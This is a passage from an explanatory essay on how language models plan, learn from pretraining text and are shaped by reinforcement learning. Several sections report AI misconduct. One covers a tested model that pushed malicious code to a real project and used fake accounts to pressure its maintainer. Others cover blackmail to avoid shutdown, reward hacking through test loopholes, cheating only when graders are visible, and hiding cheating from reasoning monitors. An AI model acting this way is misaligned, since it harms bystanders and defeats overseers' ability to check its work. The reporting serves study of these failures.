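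Games like *Civilization*, in which players build up an empire over hundreds of turns, involve longer plans and several rivals. Vox Deorum, a research project from late 2025, let two open language models set the overall strategy in *Civilization V* and left the movement of units to the game's ordinary software. Over 2,327 games, this combination was competitive with an improved version of the game's computer player. As with CICERO, the result is due to the whole system, but here the language model, rather than the other software, handled the long-term strategy.

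A specialised program needs exact rules and a quick way to play millions of games. The haulage firm has neither, and it can't practise against its rival. A general model can at least offer a sensible first guess in situations nobody has simulated. The crisis games suggest that its guesses are worst when the opponent has a reason to change its behaviour.

### Strategic conduct nobody asked for

In all these games, the rules specified the models' opponents. In July 2026, however, a model treated a bystander as an opponent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model had internet access, that the usual cyber safeguards were off, and that in nine of 43 runs it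 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

The model needed a decision from another person and tried to get it by changing what that person believed. It may have been pursuing a lasting aim of its own, such as gaining access or influence, which it would also pursue during other tasks. Or it may have been pursuing the assigned task and wouldn't stop.

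The circumstances favour persistence as the explanation for the models' conduct. Cyber Daily reports that the testers had set up the tasks wrongly, leaving no apparent solution, and that AISI thinks this pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The testers had also not thought it necessary to forbid manipulating people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive. According to a summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic had been "fairly confident" that similar conduct in an earlier model, Mythos Preview, came from trying to solve users' tasks by unwanted means and that the model had no hidden goals.

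Other findings are harder to explain by circumstances. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, against 0% to 13% for three other models. All four faced the same situation, so much of the difference must come from the model. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the attack rate did not fall when AISI told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. When asked directly, the model often agreed that the attack would be harmful, but it attacked anyway. In its reasoning, it sometimes mistook a real target for a simulated one, but never a simulated target for a real one.

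A model that was merely confused should have erred in both directions and changed course when corrected. AISI calls the pattern motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that favours whatever lets the model carry on. A system protecting an aim would behave this way, but that aim could simply be its assigned task. The replays can't show whether the model had a lasting aim or was only pursuing the assigned one, because the task was the same every time. To establish a lasting aim, researchers would have to find the model pursuing it across tasks that give it no reason to do so.

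Anthropic describes a separate case in which an autonomous agent also used pressure to further its task. After a software maintainer rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

Persistence is the better-supported explanation, but it isn't very reassuring. A readiness to deceive bystanders whenever they get in the way of finishing a task would itself be a lasting trait, even if the model had no self-interested goals. Training that rewards finished tasks could be one source of this trait.

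Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have made the models more careful, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the test, they could have adapted their behaviour to the testers, so their good behaviour is poor evidence of how they act when they believe nobody is watching.

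## What pretraining text contributes to decisions

Pretraining teaches a model how text usually continues, which affects its decisions as well as its writing. Suppose that most online advice about late deliveries recommends an apology and a refund. A model that handles a haulage firm's complaints will lean towards refunds, and an agent with access to the accounts may pay them, even if this firm's contracts promise a free delivery instead. If the prompt states the firm's rule, the model may still follow the usual practice because it saw a huge number of examples of it in pretraining.

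### Common tasks are easier

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that this would happen even on tasks with one right answer. One example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "Efmk tqdq!". Decoding either message means shifting each letter back by the same number of places.

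Decoding a message is equally hard whether its letters have been shifted 12 or 13 places in the alphabet, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online, because people use it in forums to hide spoilers. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

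The wrong answer is a fluent sentence, which Bayes' rule helps to explain. The probability of an answer given a question is proportional to

P(question | answer) × P(answer).

For a coded message, the first factor should determine the answer, because only one sentence produces that code. But a network estimates this factor imperfectly, so several sentences remain possible, and the second factor favours the one most common in ordinary text. When messages were encoded by shifting each letter 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of those whose right answer was a likely sentence and 13% of those whose right answer was an unlikely string of words.

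The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on common and rare versions of four tasks.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 76% (shift of 3) | 2% (shift of 2) |
| Make a word from a list of words | 76% (from first letters) | 3% (from second letters) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse order) |
| Apply a formula to a number | 33% (9/5 *x* + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 0% (7/5 *x* + 31) |

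Sorting numbers is a useful comparison, since web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%.

McCoy and colleagues mostly had the models answer without written working, and claimed only that rare tasks are harder for them, not impossible. Later tests show that a model can have the right rule and still fail to apply it. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked GPT-4o to write out the table of letter replacements before giving its answer. Its tables were always correct, but with a shift of 6, only 10% of its answers were right, even for texts made of real words.

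Reasoning models narrow the gap in accuracy between common and rare versions of a task. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which did about equally well on both versions. The difference returned when the tasks were made harder. If every word in a list began with "i", for instance, the model sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote far more reasoning for the rare cipher than for the common one, even where its accuracy was the same, so it seems to make up for unfamiliarity by reasoning longer.

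Models have more trouble with rules that contradict what they have learned. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with a premise that conflicted with their memorised knowledge. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller. The models tended to recite the familiar fact instead of reasoning from the new premise. A planning agent would make the same mistake if it paid the refund that other firms pay instead of following its own firm's policy.

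### Turning a rare task into a common one

Programming languages offer a larger test of the same effect. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short programming problems in Python and in five obscure languages, such as Brainfuck, which has eight commands. The code-sharing site GitHub listed 684,596 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. The best models solved every problem in Python. In the obscure languages, no model solved more than about 11%, even with documentation and several attempts.

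Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and people struggle with them too. But Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, found that agents could get around most of the difficulty. When the models could edit files and run programs without limit, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages.

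On the hardest languages, the strongest agents mostly stopped writing the obscure code by hand and, without being told to, wrote Python programs that generated it. When the researchers forbade this in Brainfuck, the number of problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Claude Opus 4.6. JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python, so the agents benefited from using a familiar language rather than from Python in particular.

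Weaker agents didn't benefit from being told about the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without a written description of the strategy, but 64 when it also had a library of working helper code. So training data seems to affect both which tasks are easy for an agent and which strategies it can carry out. A strong agent can sometimes convert an unfamiliar task into a familiar one.

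### Tracing an answer to its sources

If common text makes tasks easier, a model might be copying answers from that text or learning methods from it. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) investigated this by estimating which pretraining documents made particular answers more likely.

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. An *influence function* estimates what would happen if the document counted slightly more in training:

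influence of document *x* = −∇*f* ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*).

Here *L*(*x*) is the model's error in predicting the document, *f* is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇ denotes how each changes with the model's parameters. *H* describes how the total training error curves around the trained model. Giving the document more weight would shift the parameters by an amount proportional to −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*x*), and multiplying this by ∇*f* shows whether the shift makes the answer more or less likely. *H* is too large to compute for models with billions of parameters, so the researchers approximated it. As a check, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning data set and retrained a model, which lowered its accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

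They then ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple math questions. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the math questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

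The influential documents for mathematics mostly showed how to do the calculation. One type of question asked for the slope of the line between two points, such as (2, 3) and (5, 9), where the slope is (9 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 2. Pages with the formula, or with code that implements it, ranked in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions in the larger model, while a page that worked out this particular answer had no special importance. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents from one another.

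The five million documents are only a sample, so the models might have copied their answers from pages outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the sample did contain answers to individual steps of many arithmetic questions, but the documents with those answers were not among the most influential. However, the study covers only easy mathematics that the models already did well, and it leaves out the effects of fine-tuning.

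This is good evidence against the strongest form of Kambhampati's retrieval argument, that models piece together remembered solutions, and it supports the milder form, that they recall a general method. The cipher results are consistent with this. The slope formula works for any pair of points, but a page that explains a shift of 13 may just list which letter replaces which, and that list is useless for a shift of 12. Models probably learn a more general method when the training text presents it more generally.

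### Test problems in the training data

A high score may also come from *contamination*, meaning that the training data contained the test problems. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Developers may collect the test's own files along with the rest of the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the problems. Some may include test problems on purpose to get a better score.

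Removing exact copies of test problems from training data can leave reworded versions behind. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many of these in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had worked hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on such rewordings raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on MuSR, a reasoning test, but didn't improve results on a comparable test. A developer who looked only at MuSR would have thought the model had become better at reasoning in general. In programming, however, the gains carried over to a second test.

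Fresh problems are the usual safeguard, and Corrêa and colleagues generated new planning tasks for this reason. Publishing a test after a model's knowledge cutoff is less secure, since developers may continue training the model on newer text without saying so. Researchers can also disguise a familiar problem, as planning researchers do with random names. Musawi and Lu used ciphers because anyone can generate an unlimited number of them at the same difficulty. GPT-4o decoded every message with a shift of 3 when the answers were real words, but only 28% when they were nonsense words. Obscure programming languages also offer some protection, since developers have little commercial reason to train models on them.

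None of these safeguards removes the general planning method from the training data, and for most purposes they shouldn't. A model that learned the method from text can still use it to make plans.

### Learning to plan from records of planning

If models learn methods from text, they should be able to learn to plan from suitable records. Chess is a good test because a program can produce as many expert judgments as researchers want. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) used Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches through possible continuations, to evaluate every legal move in positions from ten million online games. The evaluations took the equivalent of 24 years on one machine and produced 15 billion examples.

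The researchers then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations from the position alone. Such a network can play without searching, by picking the move with the highest predicted value. The best one reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level. "Amortized" in the title means that the computation for planning is done during training, so that each later decision takes little computation.

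*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a newer version of Leela's network, which also plays at grandmaster level without search. Leela learns from games against itself, in which it does search, so it doesn't need Stockfish's evaluations. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained another network on Stockfish's choices and tested it on positions unlike those in its training data, since a network could play well in ordinary positions because they resemble ones it has seen.

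Language models learn from text that contains many chess games and commentary but rarely gives the value of every move a player rejected. They play much worse than models trained on those values. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported in April that no known language model had reached competition level in chess through written reasoning.

A record can also include the search itself. A*, a search algorithm, repeatedly expands the state with the lowest sum of the path length so far and the estimated length remaining. In *Beyond A\** (2024), researchers at Meta wrote out each run of the algorithm as a sequence of tokens that showed when it added a state to its list and when it removed one. They trained a transformer, Searchformer, to continue these records and then fine-tuned it. Searchformer found the shortest solution to 93.7% of unseen Sokoban puzzles and used up to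 26.8% fewer search steps than the original algorithm.

Models trained on the search records did much better than models trained only on finished plans, even when they had a tenth of the data and were five to ten times smaller. Bachmann and Nagarajan's road problem suggests a reason. A model that learns from finished plans has to work out the whole route before it writes the first step, whereas each entry in a search record follows from the ones before it.

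These experiments show that training on prediction can produce a strong planner. But they relied on algorithms that could supply reliable examples, and no equivalent of Stockfish exists to rate every price a haulage firm might have charged.

### Text about AI systems

Pretraining text also describes AI systems, in science fiction, news reports and research on AI safety. Many of these systems deceive people or resist being switched off. A model that has to act as "an AI assistant" might base its behavior on these descriptions.

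Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced important decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

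The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's values. The researchers call the second choice misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. They generated the synthetic documents from scenarios based on articles, and kept scenarios based on textbooks separate to check whether the effect spread beyond those scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

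| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook scenarios. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The rise from 45% to 51% did not appear in the textbook scenarios, and because choosing at random would give 50%, it could partly mean that the model's choices became less consistent.

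All four models then went through the same further training, on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 34% of the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the one that had read good examples. Even the model that had read bad examples ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has learned to represent clearly. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

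Tice and colleagues tested choices between two written options, which are much easier than acting well over a long task, and they did not use reinforcement learning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) went further in both respects. The researchers studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They argue that because safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, the model fell back on what pretraining text had taught it to expect of an AI when it acted as an agent. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories of AI systems behaving admirably, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In their experiments, such improvements lasted through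 reinforcement learning.

In March 2026, OpenAI followed up the work of Tice and colleagues in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear when models learned to reason, and found no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

Baines and colleagues tested an AI dispatcher that assigns crews to trading voyages. They first trained the model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter, under which work is shared fairly among qualified crews regardless of cost. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples were consistent with either following the charter or minimizing cost. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the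 time.

Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with decisions that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's choice. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

The results from Anthropic and from Baines and colleagues are compatible if pretraining text mainly affects decisions that later training leaves open. Anthropic's later training pushed in the same direction as its documents, whereas a few of the dispatcher's examples pushed the other way. Baines and colleagues ran most settings only once, and they acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. Still, their result should worry anyone who relies on such documents alone, because real training data probably contains more than a few examples that reward the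 wrong thing.

Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence even without examples that contradicted it. In a version of the experiment without written reasoning, training on the charter raised the share of decisions that followed it by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

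## What reinforcement learning adds to planning

Driving directions give a route but rarely include the comparison of routes used to choose it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a model can learn to continue such directions almost perfectly without learning to choose a route, and they designed a small task to demonstrate this.

### A star with one hard step

The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead away from a centre and never meet. The prompt lists the links in scrambled order and names the centre and a target at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the target. Suppose the centre is 7 and there are three arms:

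7 → 31 → 12 → 88

7 → 45 → 3 → 60

7 → 22 → 94 → 16

If the target is 60, the answer is 7, 45, 3, 60. It is quick to find by reading the links backwards, because only 3 leads to 60, only 45 leads to 3, and only 7 leads to 45.

During training, the model is given the correct answer up to that point before it predicts each node. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

| Answer so far | Correct next node | Simplest rule that finds it |
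|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45 | Trace the arm back from 60 |
| 7, 45 | 3 | Find the link that starts at 45 |
| 7, 45, 3 | 60 | Find the link that starts at 3 |

The rule in the last two rows is easy to learn and doesn't involve the target. Once the model has learned it, only the first row still requires tracing the arm back. The model can't learn to do this gradually, because tracing two of the three links correctly leads to a wrong node, just as tracing none of them does. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to find the right procedure grows exponentially with the length of the arm. With ten candidate operations for each of five links, there are 100,000 combinations to try.

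The researchers trained two transformers and Mamba, a network with a different design, on 200,000 graphs of the same shape as the test graphs. The models learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they chose the correct arm about as often as random guessing would, half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When they were given the first node of a random arm, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not the target was there.

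The proposed remedy replaces the earlier nodes of the answer with a meaningless token, so that the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This was usually too hard for the models to learn even the training examples. It worked on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned the last nodes of the path first. Training them to write the path in reverse was far more effective, since every node then follows from the one before.

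*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) examines why models fail even with two arms and paths of five nodes. It found that models can learn the task with ordinary next-token training in other settings, and that showing the model the same graph with different targets helps. This makes sense, because the first node is then the only thing that distinguishes the start of one answer from another. The failure therefore depends partly on how the examples present the problem.

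A reasoning model can instead write "60, 3, 45, 7" in its working and then copy the path out in the right order. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that examples with written working can make otherwise unlearnable tasks learnable, and point out that their own models had to give the first node without any working. But people seldom write such working down, so a model needs another way to learn to produce it.

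### Learning from eight attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own text rather than from a correct answer, and its reward depends only on the result. A model that follows the wrong arm perfectly therefore gets no reward. When answers can be checked, the model can also practise on millions of problems without anyone writing solutions.

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called group relative policy optimisation, which compares several attempts at the same problem. The weight of an attempt with reward *r* is

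*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the star graph and two reach the target. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. The algorithm changes the network's parameters to make the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely, in proportion to these weights.

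| Successes out of eight | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no update | no update |

A rare success has a large effect on training, but the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups contain a success. If it solves the problem on 0.1% of its attempts, fewer than 1% of groups do.

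On the star graph, a model that picks arms at random already succeeds often enough to learn. If some of its attempts include a little backwards tracing in the written steps, those attempts succeed more often, and training makes the tracing more common. If the model writes no steps, it still has to learn to do the whole procedure internally, and the reward gives it no more information about the missing links than the correct first node did.

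### One reward for thousands of steps

The calculation gives every token in an attempt the same weight. If an agent spends 40 steps on a pointless search, then finds the fault at step 41 and passes the tests, the update also makes the pointless search more likely. Working out which steps deserve the reward is the problem of *credit assignment*.

Over many attempts the errors should average out, because pointless searches also turn up in failures. But this takes more attempts when each decision matters less. Suppose that about a quarter of attempts succeed and that one decision raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. It takes around 300 attempts, half with that decision and half without, before the difference in success rates is twice the typical chance variation. For a decision that raises the chance by one percentage point, it takes around 30,000. Long tasks contain many such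 small decisions, and each attempt also takes longer to run.

One response is to choose tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds. Bae and colleagues (2026) do this continuously in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. A curriculum, which moves from easier tasks to harder ones, serves the same purpose.

Another approach is to shorten the part of the task that the model has to do. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues give the model the beginning of a correct solution and ask it only for the rest. As the model improves, they reveal less. The model can then get a reward after a few steps instead of hundreds, and it learns the earlier steps once it can do the later ones. This would help little on the star graph if the solution consisted only of the path, because the revealed beginning would contain the one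 hard choice.

A developer can also save the situation halfway through a task, run several attempts from there and compare them only with each other. Any difference in their results must come from what happened after that point or from chance. Like AgentRewind, this works only where software can restore the environment.

Sutton's own best-known answer is temporal-difference learning, which doesn't wait for the final result. A second predictor learns to estimate the eventual reward, *V*, from any situation. When an action leads from situation *s* to *s*′, its credit is

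*r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *r* is any reward received on the way. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of completing all of this month's deliveries at 60% before the truck's service and 80% after it. The decision to have the service then earns a credit of 0.2 at once, although any breakdown would have been weeks away. The predictor can only know this if it has seen enough breakdowns, and a wrong estimate would reinforce wrong decisions. Comparing a group of attempts does away with this second predictor. That makes training simpler, but leaves the final result to do all the work.

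All these methods make better use of attempts, but they don't make the attempts faster. A model can try a proof thousands of times in an afternoon, while testing a real price means keeping it in place for weeks. This is one likely reason for the gap METR and OpenAI measured between work a program can check and work that calls for judgment.

### New skills or better odds

A reinforcement learning update can only strengthen behavior that the model has already produced at least once. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to use what it already had.

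Researchers test this by allowing a model several attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. They call the result *pass@k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

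| Attempts per problem | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Training has made this model far more useful but has also narrowed what it can do. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same reversal of scores in real models. They compared models trained on verifiable tasks with their base models, across several model families, training algorithms, and tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt, but the base models scored higher when each had many. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning.

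A base model can guess the right answer to a mathematics problem even when its reasoning makes no sense, which would inflate its score over many attempts. But the finding also holds for programming, where luck is a much weaker explanation because the code has to pass tests.

For planning, though, ability and reliability become harder to separate as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step plan about once in 38,000 attempts, if its mistakes are independent and it can't repair them. At 99% per step, it succeeds on 37% of attempts. A haulage firm can make its March deliveries only once, so it needs a reliable model, even if one could say that the base model had the ability all along because a correct plan was always among its possible outputs.

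There is also evidence that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argue that earlier experiments stopped too soon and relied too heavily on mathematics, which models had already practised extensively. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 updates on a mixture that also included programming, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same argument for training with a curriculum.

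Reinforcement learning can create skill from almost nothing, as it did when Leela's chess network learned by playing against itself. Researchers disagree about how far language models explore during their usual reinforcement learning. Short training on familiar problems seems mainly to raise the probability of answers the model could already give, while long or carefully staged training can probably add more. o1-preview was much better at formal planning than earlier models, but OpenAI hasn't released its base model, so outsiders can't run it a few hundred times on the same problems to see whether it could already solve them.

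### What else the reward teaches

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward. If a program gives the reward when a company's records show a parcel as delivered, an agent that can edit the records can earn the reward without delivering the parcel. This is called *reward hacking*, and an agent that is better at planning is also better at finding ways to do it.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested how easily models learn reward hacking and whether learning it changes them in other ways. They trained four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS, on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. One loophole let a model use a configuration file to make the testing software report success whatever the program did.

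In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described them. Both Olmo models then learned to use them, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

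Golechha and colleagues conclude that models consistently learn to cheat but that broader misconduct follows only sometimes. On a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, the smaller Olmo model did so in 65% of cases after one training run and 39% after another. On three other tests of misconduct, its rates were between 2.5% and 10%. A comparison model that trained without loopholes also became somewhat more prone to misconduct, so cheating can't explain all of the change. The larger Olmo model got clearly worse than its comparison model, but in a third version of the experiment, the larger GPT-OSS model behaved better after training than before.

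A later experiment, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, suggests one reason. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on all sorts of graded tasks. On requests unrelated to grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things when it was told in a prompt that it would be graded and the grader was in plain view. The model had learned a strategy specific to graded situations, so anyone who tested it only on other requests would have missed it.

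This training does not inevitably lead to reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a comparison of models by the security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The comparison covers finished models, so it doesn't show which stage of training caused the differences. Researchers at Google DeepMind were surprised to find that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with later stages such as reinforcement learning contributing less. They warn that this may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

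### Penalising what a model writes

If a model's written reasoning shows that it plans to cheat, developers could penalise it for that. The model can then avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or it can keep cheating without writing about it, which often means giving up less reward.

OpenAI ran this experiment in 2025. According to Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*, the researchers used GPT-4o to monitor the reasoning of an unreleased model as it worked on programming tasks. The model had often openly stated its intention to cheat. Under the penalty, it learned to hide this and kept cheating.

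A model's reasoning may stop revealing that it cheated even if training never penalises the reasoning itself. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, reports that in simple artificial tasks, penalising a model for admitting in its final answer that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning. The same network writes both, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. These experiments are early and small. Golechha and colleagues also saw models work honestly towards a solution in their reasoning and then use a loophole they hadn't mentioned, although the training didn't penalise mentions of cheating. This happened more often when the training held the model closer to its original behaviour.

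Companies still learn useful things from reading what their models write. Google avoids training directly against its monitors so that it can keep monitoring the reasoning, according to its safety report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. By Mowshowitz's account, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and the model can often get past the monitors when it has a motive to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. If that holds generally, monitors are most dependable for long, difficult plans, which a model can't easily work out without writing them down.

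### Does a reward give a model a goal?

Sutton objected that nothing makes one of a language model's outputs right and another wrong. In his conversation with Patel, he contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where the right action is the one that gets reward. By that standard, training on verifiable tasks does make some outputs right and others wrong, because a checker accepts or rejects each proof and training adjusts the model accordingly.

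Sutton doesn't think this rescues the approach. Patel suggested that imitating people gives a model reasonable ways of approaching problems, so that it gets some answers right and can learn from those. Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be about something one can check, and that text prediction offers nothing to check. Patel's argument is stronger. A network that wrote random tokens would practically never produce a valid proof, so almost every group of eight attempts would give it nothing to learn from. Pretraining makes successes common enough to learn from, and rewards based on results can then correct what the model learned from text.

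The models' behaviour also looks goal-directed in a way imitation alone doesn't explain. In the AI Security Institute's experiment, models used loopholes that their instructions told them to avoid, because doing so had earned reward. Hacker Opus behaved differently depending on whether a grader was present. Neither case proves that the model represents reward as a goal. It may have learned many habits that each tend to earn reward. A good test would be to change what the grader rewards, tell the model, and see whether it changes its plan without further training.

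Sutton's second objection, which reward training doesn't resolve, is that a language model isn't surprised by what happens, in the sense that an unexpected event doesn't change it. Patel replied that a model can notice in its written reasoning that an approach has failed and try another. That is a real adjustment, but it lasts only as long as the text stays in the context window or the agent's notes. The models that played *Earthborne Rangers* 30 times in a row could take notes and still didn't improve.

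Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the empirical world matters for the same reason. A developer could reward a model for profits in a simulated haulage market, and the model would then have a goal, in his terms. It would learn how the simulated customers react to a price. If real customers reacted differently, its parameters would not change until someone retrained it.

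## What out-of-date training data does

Companies retrain their models only occasionally, so a model's information goes out of date between releases. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that continually training a large model on new text can be impractical and can damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Companies usually publish a model's knowledge cutoff, but much of what the model learned may be years older than that date suggests.

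### Why the stated cutoff misleads

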